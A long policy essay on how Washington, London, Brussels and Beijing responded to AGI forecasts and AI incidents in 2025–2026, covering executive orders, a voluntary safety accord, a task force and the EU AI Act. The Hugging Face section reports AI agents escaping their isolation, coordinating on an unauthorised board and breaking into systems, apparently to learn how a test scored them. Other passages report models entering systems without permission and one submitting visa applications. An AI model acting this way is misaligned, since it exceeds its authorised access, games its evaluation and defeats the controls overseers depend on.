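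Days later Trump signed a memorandum on AI for the military and intelligence services. It calls for faster adoption and for systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable", in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Controllability is close to what alignment researchers work on. But the memorandum covers systems the government itself uses, and a model can be dangerous before any government buys it.

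Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the two documents as a turn towards a more custodial policy after a year in which companies were relatively free of constraints. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) stresses that developers face no formal requirements and that AI safety "isn't the centerpiece". Klare is right about the direction, since the White House mostly removed rules in 2025, but Axios better describes policy as it stood in June.

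Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, Newsday reports. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed parts of it, but in *Warner Statement on Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2026) he accused the administration of having "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year". He had a point, because Biden's AI Safety Institute had agreed voluntary access to new models with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and the June order contained nothing as strong as Biden's reporting duty. Rep. Don Beyer objected in *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response to Trump’s Latest AI Executive Order* that companies could still release powerful models without any meaningful evaluation.

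Sen. Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act on 21 July. The bill would require the most advanced models to be tested in a secure environment before deployment and create a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026). Curi (2026) notes in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner’s AI plan* that Warner had made AI a defining issue of his re-election campaign in Virginia, where data centres are contentious.

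By August Democrats were also complaining that nobody could tell how the voluntary review worked. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, describes a letter in which five senators called the administration's handling of new Anthropic and OpenAI models unpredictable and its standards for national security risk opaque. Two days later *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported the same complaint from inside the industry. Secrecy may be justified for a test that reveals how to attack a power grid. But a small developer can't prepare for a standard it can't see, while a large one with staff in Washington can probably find out what it is.

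### The Hugging Face breach and the calls to slow down

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out during a cybersecurity test, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR investigated and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test scored them.

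The breach was a focusing event that didn't fit well into the cybersecurity frame officials had adopted in June, because no criminal or foreign state was behind it and the agents had started with a task from their own developer. Congress could respond quickly because some members already had proposals. Warner introduced his bill the day after OpenAI traced the attack, so he must have drafted it earlier, with Mythos and the June order in mind. In September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*.

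Companies then began to ask for restraint. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

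By 14 September Trump had rejected guardrails and written that the only one AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*. At the end of the month he was still promising never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. This should trouble anyone who thinks that getting officials' attention is the hard part. Trump knew about the break-ins, and the heads of the companies that made the most capable models were telling him they wanted to slow down. But since before the breach he had held that China would win if American companies slowed.

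### The accord and the new name for AI

On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary agreement with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the terms. A company that trains and deploys frontier models should have internal controls that monitor the models' capabilities and alignment and stop them from hacking into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure that managers fix the problems the auditors find.

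The accord was written with the summer's incidents in mind. By then, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed their own incidents. The companies' 2023 promises to Biden had covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, watermarks for AI-generated images, and bias. The 2026 accord mentions alignment and covers models that act against their developers' wishes, which is much closer to what people who expect AGI soon fear.

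The accord is narrower than the 2023 promises in other ways. In 2023 the companies promised to report flaws and risks publicly, but under the accord the reports go to the board, and the public may never see them. Amazon and Microsoft made the 2023 promises but are not among the accord's six signatories. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories said it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, while Trump called them morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

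The accord takes up only one of Amodei's three proposals, outside evaluators. It sets no limit on the pace of development, but the companies agreed to meet regularly about safety standards, which might give them a place to discuss pace.

On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) explains that federal agencies must, as far as the law allows, write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Mentions of superintelligence in federal documents will therefore rise hugely in October 2026, but the rise will not be evidence of greater official interest in it.

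### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its stated purpose is "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). It has three vice chairs, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vance and the defence secretary are members. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, also names the Treasury secretary as a member. Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice are outside participants.

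The choice of Clayton gives intelligence officials a central position in AI policy. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* cites a *Washington Post* report that intelligence agencies had been seeking a larger role in evaluating advanced models. The agencies are good at keeping secrets and judging foreign rivals but have less practice regulating American companies in public.

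The charter gives the task force 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. It must also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the 120 days began on 15 October, when members adopted the charter at their first official meeting, so the report is due on 12 February 2027.

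The task force acted before it had a charter. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces the task force's first "action" to an incident at Anthropic in which, according to a State Department spokesman, a model under test had submitted visa applications. The leaders then warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Michael is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). At the October meeting, the members also asked the president's science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk, including "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White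 House account of the meeting.

Clayton justifies this approach by citing competition. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the *Wall Street Journal*. He expects ways of governing AI to develop through dialogue, and has pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he once chaired, and the Federal Reserve handle risk. These are odd examples for a voluntary system, since banks talk frankly to the Federal Reserve's examiners partly because the Federal Reserve can fine them and restrict what they do. For dialogue with AI companies to work the same way, Congress will probably have to give some agency similar powers.

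Kupor sounds more like a regulator. MeriTalk reports that in October he said officials would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". He suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards, while the government could still check their findings and take enforcement action. He also mentioned product-liability law as an existing tool. He opposed a general slowdown because adversaries would carry on, and said "There is no magical kill switch". That is a serious objection to the United States stopping alone, but a weak one to a law that requires companies to report incidents or submit to audits, since neither would slow development by much. It also doesn't apply to a slowdown that China agrees to join. Washington and Beijing had announced a dialogue on AI in September.

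Democrats doubted that a task force could do the job. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that the administration had no durable strategy backed by authority from Congress. Her objection would stand even if the task force's report were excellent, because a later president could dissolve the task force as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order. Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether the task force would produce concrete protections or only publicity, which will be easier to judge in February.

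### The midterm elections

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. They will have at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group that publishes a podcast about AI risk. Rob Wiblin, the podcast's host, thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the swing against the Republicans. He cites polls in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He also cites polling in which 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

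Wiblin wants much stricter rules and is not a neutral judge of how much the election was about AI. The polls probably exaggerate how far voters will push their representatives, because telling a pollster that safety matters takes no effort. Concerns about data centres and jobs also feed hostility to AI, and a voter who is angry about an electricity bill may have no view on AGI. Still, more than thirty times as many respondents chose "too quickly" as "too slowly", a gap that is hard to explain by the wording of the question.

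The president's veto matters more than the majority. If every Democrat supported an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so the bill would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 40 in the House. Hawley and a few other Republican senators have pushed for action on AI, so finding four looks feasible. Wiblin doubts that enough Republicans would vote to override a veto unless the bill were watered down until it did little.

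He sees other ways for Congress to act. Legislators could pass measures that both parties like, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft by China. They could attach AI provisions to bills that a president finds hard to veto, as they did with the Pentagon's steering committee. The Senate can hold up nominees, and committees of either chamber can make company staff answer questions under oath. Hearings may be the most useful in the short term, because officials and legislators still depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose, and Congress can issue subpoenas without the president's signature.

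Wiblin thinks minds in Congress changed mostly because of the Hugging Face breach and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who left in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone. He guesses that Trump, or enough Republicans to overrule him, will move only after something at least as shocking. This is an insider's impression, and nobody has surveyed members of Congress to check it. Coxon's warning was about the future, but his resignation gave reporters a person and a date, which most forecasts lack.

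### The December deadlines

On 3 December, members of the task force met the companies that had signed the accord, and the White House announced a timetable. The timetable's wording, as reported by CNA, is firmer for some items than for others.

| Deadline | What the companies undertook | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | "agreed to" |
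| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor alignment and keep models out of systems they should not enter | "agreed to" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | "committed to" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | "will aim to" |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. The deadlines do help, because the companies had agreed in September on what they "should" do, and nobody could have shown that one of them had failed to do it. By New Year's Day, an outsider will be able to ask each company for its auditor's name.

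Very little of this is enforceable against AI developers. The renaming order and the June order bind federal agencies, and the defence act binds the Pentagon. No federal agency can fine a developer for breaking the accord itself. Ordinary law still applies to AI companies, including the law on product liability and on breaking into computers, but it mostly takes effect after the damage is done. Consumer law might reach a little further, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public and has pursued firms that broke their published privacy promises. The commission, whose chairman sits on the task force, could in principle do the same to a company that announced safety audits and never carried them out. But the case would be difficult, and an administration that believes in self-policing might not bring it.

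The auditors will also have a conflict of interest, because the companies choose and pay them. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but the law sets standards for financial audits and a public board inspects the auditors' work. Kupor's proposal to let officials check the findings would address part of this problem if it became a rule.

By early December the task force had a charter, a timetable and a commissioned report, and had assigned the work on incident reporting. The companies' first deadline was still four weeks away. Anthropic had already let METR's staff into its offices in October, though under its own agreement with METR.

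### Whether forecasts or incidents came first

| Case | What prompted it | How officials framed it | Grade of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House report, 2016 | Progress in AI, including AlphaGo | Long-term research; AGI decades away | Statements |
| Biden's order, 2023 | ChatGPT, GPT-4 and experts' warnings | Safety and security | Institutions with access; binding rules |
| Senate working group, 2024 | Hearings and experts' warnings | A risk to define and study | Statements |
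| Revocation, January 2025 | An election pledge | Innovation and dominance | Removal of binding rules |
| Pentagon steering committee, December 2025 | Expectation of AGI | Military planning | Staff and money |
| June order, 2026 | Mythos | Cybersecurity | Institutions with voluntary access |
| Accord, September 2026 | Break-ins by AI agents; companies' calls for pacing | Self-policing | Statements |
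| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Follow-up to the accord; then the visa incident | Leadership and incident reporting | Staff and money |
| Timetable, December 2026 | Follow-up to the accord | Self-policing | Statements |

In the autumn of 2026, Washington's attention to AGI followed incidents, whereas in the Senate in 2024 and in the defence act it followed forecasts. Biden's order and the June order followed demonstrations of what a model could do, before anyone had suffered serious harm from it. The strictest measure in the table came in 2023, before AI agents had broken into anything, which suggests that strong rules don't depend on incidents.

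Differences between the Biden and Trump administrations may only show that Biden was willing to regulate AI companies and Trump isn't, so it is fairer to compare Trump's administration in 2025 and 2026. In 2025 its officials heard that AGI might arrive within their term, and they kept removing rules. In 2026 they asked for early access to new models after Mythos and signed a safety accord after the break-ins. Forecasts had also shortened by then and an election was approaching, so those may have contributed to the change. But the contents of each document match the event before it. The June order is about software flaws, and the accord is about models that enter systems without authorization.

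METR's report of 5 November is the closest thing to a test of what a forecast can do by itself, because it gave officials the best evidence so far that AI was speeding up its own development and described no break-in. Four weeks later the task force met several of the companies that such a finding concerns most. The White House statement covered auditors, controls and board reviews, and included an assurance that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. CNA's account of the statement contains nothing about automated AI research. Officials may be saving that subject for their February report.

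## How London, Brussels and Beijing responded

On 30 November 2026, three days before the White House announced its December timetable, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs parts of a letter from the government's AI Security Institute about companies using AI to build their next models, a subject the timetable left out. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute thought AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though it was "highly uncertain". Britain has no law that would let Burnham halt the training or release of such a model. The European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, under a law that sets no date for AGI. China's government could stop almost any AI project in the country, and outsiders disagree about whether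 it is trying to build AGI.

### The United Kingdom

The British government turned its attention to extreme risks from AI in 2023, in the months after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, reports that the government put £100 million into a taskforce on the new models early that year. In November the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration. Wasil and Durgin quote its warning of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Sunak also turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

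A week later the King's Speech, which sets out the government's bills for the coming session, contained nothing on AI. Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons technology committee, had asked that summer for a short, focused bill. He warned that this was probably the last chance for significant legislation before 2025, according to The Independent's *Lack of AI Bill disappointing, says technology committee chairman*.

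Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). Ministers planned a narrow bill requiring companies to submit their models to the institute for testing. Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare* reports that they postponed it to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid putting off investors. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, then promised a "comprehensive" bill for the next session that would also cover copyright. By March 2026 there was still "no bill, no consultation and very little comment", according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*.

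In February 2025 Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. In his speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", but he also listed how AI could undermine human control among the things the institute's scientists were studying. The institute dropped its work on bias and freedom of speech and gained a team on criminal misuse, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. This was a loss for people who worry about discrimination by algorithms, but for those who worry about AGI it was mostly a change of wording, and it may have helped the institute survive a hostile year.

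The institute has kept growing. Minfin's *Король Чарльз зібрав лідерів ШІ у Британії* (2026) cites government figures of more than 100 technical staff, over 30 models tested and a budget of £66 million for 2025–26. But it relies on developers' goodwill. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in August 2026 that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. He added that ministers would consider legislation if voluntary arrangements stopped working.

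They stopped working, at least in part, within weeks. Reporter.gr's *Ο βασιλιάς Κάρολος σε ρόλο διαμεσολαβητή για να μην ξεφύγει η Τεχνητή*, which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the institute told MPs in September it had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 for testing, and neither had any other safety agency outside the United States. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked foreign testers' access to such models. The block can't have covered everything, because the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in about the same period, and by 12 October it was testing new American models again. Still, the episode shows that the institute has little power to demand access. A British statute could have made testing a condition of selling in Britain, although it couldn't have forced an American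 company to defy its own government.

Parliament has pressed for more. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) gives the bill's definition of superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because of its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. Defining it by the danger avoids the argument over what counts as AGI. The ban would be hard to enforce, since an inspector would have to show that a system could overpower the state without running a live test. Sobel also lacked government support, and backbenchers' bills rarely become law.

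In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and to amend a cybersecurity bill before Parliament to cover loss-of-control risks. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, replied that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also noted that the duty to report incidents might apply only to the hospitals and power companies that an AI attacks (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*).

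The most detailed demand came in November from the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists ten gaps the committee found, including that nobody has a legal right to examine a model, developers don't have to report incidents, and no official can halt unsafe development. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session and a regulator that could pause high-risk training. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, and the regulator would be separate from the institute. This separation makes sense because researchers who need a company's cooperation would find it awkward to punish that company.

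Burnham's statements on 30 November went further than his predecessors', but he didn't adopt the committee's bill. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* lists a Cabinet committee on AI with him as chair, £500 million for testing and cyber defence, and a "Manchester Compact" on AI that Britain will seek during its G20 presidency in 2027. The release mentions the cybersecurity bill but no law for frontier developers. Burnham has admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to give AI a minister in the Cabinet, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

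The institute's letter is the clearest British case of a forecast reaching the top of government. It described a trend and where it might lead, and within days the prime minister was repeating it in public. Recent cyberattacks also helped the letter get attention. The work and pensions ministry had just been forced to take services offline by an attack that Burnham believed AI tools had enabled, and he said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

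### The European Union

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI by use and placed the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. This approach did not suit models that could do many things. Kraus recounts that France first proposed extending the law to such models and then, about 18 months later, joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. By then France had Mistral, an AI start-up whose co-founder Cédric O, a former minister, warned that heavy compliance costs could kill it.

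The final Act kept the rules. Since August 2025 developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks found, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

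None of these duties depends on when AGI arrives. The threshold measures computing power, which a company can calculate before it finishes training. The Act's preamble does address AGI's dangers. It repeats the Bletchley wording about control and human intent almost exactly, and adds the risk of models copying themselves or training other models. The Act has a weakness that matters for recursive self-improvement, because its duties apply to models that a company places on the European market. A developer that used its best model only in its own laboratory in California might argue that the Act doesn't cover it.

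Companies campaigned to "stop the clock" on the AI Act because the technical standards for its high-risk rules were late. 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) blamed the lateness mainly on industry. The campaign largely worked. The high-risk duties will now start in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The delay is a loss for people whom hiring software rejects, but it has little to do with AGI, because the start date for the rules on general-purpose models did not change.

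### Von der Leyen's forecast

The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has used an AGI forecast in public, but to argue for a more flexible EU budget. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, given on 20 May 2025 and reprinted by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, she said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." She used this as an example of how unpredictable the world had become, and governments had allocated 90% of the budget in advance.

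Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked where von der Leyen's forecast had come from. After a long process, the Commission disclosed that she had relied on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to the scientists' letter in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025). The scientists called these "marketing statements" and asked her to retract her own statement. Their letter had 73 signatories when it came out, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and later more than 200. A spokesperson answered that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI within a year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*.

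The forecast's "next year" ends on 31 December 2026. The forecast came true early if "approach" means matching experts on hard questions, but it has almost certainly failed if the word means reaching AGI. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But by OpenAI's own estimate, its agents still fail most research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The older forecast of 2050 also still had support, as it was the median of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in the spring of 2026.

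The scientists were right about the sources, because a government that wants a forecast should ask people who don't profit from the answer. But the letter didn't show that progress was slow, and events over the following year supported the chief executives' view much more than the scientists'. Von der Leyen's inference was also modest, since a flexible budget would be sensible even if she were wrong by ten years.

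More expensive policies were based on similar expectations. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025), Shrishak and Birhane cite the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expects the next frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They object to spending public money and electricity on that expectation. In 2025, then, the Commission's belief in AGI mainly led it to support building more AI in Europe.

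By September 2026 von der Leyen had changed her emphasis. In her annual address to the European Parliament, she said that "the dangers of self-improving models are becoming ever more apparent", named the Hugging Face incident as the moment when developers raised the alarm, and called for Europe to "pace the frontier" (Eunews, *AI and climate*, 2026). She also said that Europe didn't need to develop frontier technology to benefit from it most. *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift from the year before. A government that has stopped trying to develop frontier AI first has little to lose by supporting a slowdown.

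Von der Leyen based her warning on statements by the heads of American AI companies, who had also been her source for the date she gave in 2025. She offered an invitation to the leading laboratories and joint work with Britain and Canada on testing and early warning. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) sums up her steps against AI-enabled hacking as "partnerships and a meeting". In October about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a body to set containment standards for the whole industry. Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026) reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, stressed that the AI Act could already deal with uncontrolled AI. That may be true of the law as written, but her powers to enforce it were only ten weeks old.

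### China

In July 2017 China's State Council issued the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Many writers credit AlphaGo with prompting the plan. The Go program beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie in May 2017. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, in *AI Superpowers* (2018), calls AlphaGo's success China's "Sputnik moment". Two professors who had advised the government told the *New York Times* that Lee Sedol's defeat had a profound effect on Chinese politicians.

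The match against Ke Jie ended six weeks before the date on the plan, which is too little time for ministries to write and agree on a national strategy. The earlier match is more likely to have prompted the plan, but the Chinese Academy of Engineering had begun work on an "AI 2.0" strategy in 2015, before either match. AlphaGo probably gave planners who were already at work a much better hearing, as Birkland's account of focusing events would predict. A striking demonstration can get a government's attention without determining its policy, and officials in Washington had still decided after AlphaGo that AGI could wait.

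Official Chinese statements about AGI are hard to interpret because the usual term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI" such as ChatGPT. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo, its top leadership, used the term when it called for attention to developing the technology and preventing risks. Some foreign readers took this as a decision to pursue AGI, but the statement came five months after ChatGPT's release and may have meant only that China should have good chatbots. Wasil and Durgin began their search of Chinese sources with the same term, so their collection has the same ambiguity.

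The passages on loss of control are clearer. In 2024 TC260, China's main committee for cybersecurity standards, told providers of generative AI to pay close attention to long-term risks and to treat with caution any model able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". Its rules on speech are far more exact. A provider must suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day, so a company can tell whether it has complied. The committee's attention to loss of control was genuine, but it had not yet produced a rule that an inspector could check, because almost any conduct could count as caution.

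Chinese officials have since returned to the subject. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* of September 2024 warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself and try to seize control from humans, and a revised version a year later made preventing loss of control one of its principles. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and asked for early warning and emergency response. Some prominent scientists go further. Wasil and Durgin quote computer scientists at Peking University who wrote that an intelligence explosion would "inevitably be catastrophic" by default. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University signed a joint statement with Western colleagues on catastrophic risks within our lifetimes. Wasil and Durgin favoured quoting people likely to advise the government, but the government may not follow their advice.

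In 2026 Beijing agreed to hold talks on AI with Washington, and the chairman of a Chinese expert committee on AI governance attended an AI safety meeting that King Charles held in Scotland. But China was suspicious of American companies' calls for a joint slowdown, according to Reporter.gr. Its suspicion is understandable, since those companies were ahead.

### Is Beijing racing for AGI?

Those who think China is racing to build AGI can cite statements by its company leaders. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said AGI is his firm's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the final goal. They can also cite one translation of the Politburo's 2023 phrase.

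The government's own targets suggest that it is prioritising the wide use of AI over a sprint for AGI. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for more than 70% uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Xi asked in April 2025 for AI development to be strongly oriented towards applications. A state sprinting for AGI would be more likely to concentrate its scarce chips in one or two projects and set goals for what their models could do. Chips are scarce in China, which had 15% of the world's AI supercomputing performance in 2025, compared with about 75% for the United States, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Kraus cites.

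This scarcity makes the evidence harder to interpret. A government that wanted AGI but had a fifth of its rival's computing power might emphasise applications because it had no better option, and might keep a serious AGI programme secret. On the public record, Beijing mainly wants AI used throughout its economy and is content to let its companies pursue AGI at the same time. That seems more likely than a state-led race, but the leadership could change this policy within months, especially if it came to believe that the United States was about to achieve AGI.

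### Why Britain tested and Brussels legislated

| Government and date | Trigger | Frame | Action | Grade of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2023 | ChatGPT, GPT-4 and experts' warnings | Extreme risks | Bletchley summit; AI Safety Institute | Institution with voluntary access |
| UK, November 2026 | The institute's letter; cyberattacks | Human control | Cabinet committee; money; G20 proposal | Staff and money |
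| EU, 2021–2026 | A law already in progress, then ChatGPT | Product safety and systemic risk | Duties on general-purpose models | Binding rules |
| EU, September 2026 | Hugging Face breach; company leaders' warnings | Pacing the frontier | Invitation to the laboratories | Statements |
| China, 2017 | Existing plans, helped by AlphaGo | Industrial leadership | National AI plan | Staff and money |
| China, 2023–2025 | ChatGPT and the spread of AI | Controlled development and wide use | Content rules; AI Plus; safety frameworks | Binding rules on content; mostly guidance on loss of control |

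Much of the difference between Britain's response and the EU's came from the options each had in early 2023. The EU already had an AI bill moving through its institutions, so anyone worried about ChatGPT could propose an amendment. In Kingdon's terms, the proposal existed before the problem arose. Britain had no such bill, but its prime minister could create a taskforce and hire researchers without waiting for Parliament.

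Britain and the EU also had different things to offer developers. Companies want to sell to the EU's roughly 450 million people, so the Commission can attach conditions to market access. Britain has a much smaller market, but it has excellent researchers and close ties with American security agencies. A company may welcome tests by people who understand its model and won't fine it. This gave British ministers a reason to avoid a statute, since a developer that feared punishment might show the institute less. Their wish to please the Trump administration was another reason.

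A predicted date for AGI is more useful for justifying a new institute than for writing a law. Sunak could tell the Treasury that the danger might come soon and that nobody in government understood the models. A law that named AGI would have needed a definition that 27 member states could accept, but the Act could cover the same models by setting a threshold for computing operations. That threshold is crude, because a company may find ways to get more capability out of less computing power, and the Commission would then have to update its rules.

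The British institute can find a dangerous model but must then ask the developer to act. The EU's Act already covers several of the ten areas where MPs found gaps in Britain, including access to models, incident reporting and powers to restrict a model. The Commission can give orders, but it needs people who can judge whether a developer's safety report is sound. Von der Leyen's plan for joint testing with Britain would help meet that need.

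### Have democracies retreated from AI safety?

Kraus argued in August 2025 that governments had turned away from AI safety. He noted that the G7's statement on AI that summer didn't contain the word "safety", although the group had discussed risks at length for the previous two years. The Paris summit in February had emphasised investment rather than the dangers discussed at Bletchley. Britain and the United States had renamed their AI safety institutes, and the Commission had withdrawn a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI. He blamed Trump's return, but also competition with China, lobbying and the fact that AI had become profitable. He pointed out that France had turned against strict rules a year before Trump's election.

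He was right about the mood, but his evidence is mostly communiqués, speeches and names, which are the weakest form of attention and the quickest to change. The EU's duties on general-purpose models took effect nine days before his article appeared, and they were stronger than anything the democracies had agreed in their supposedly safer years. The British institute kept testing under its new name.

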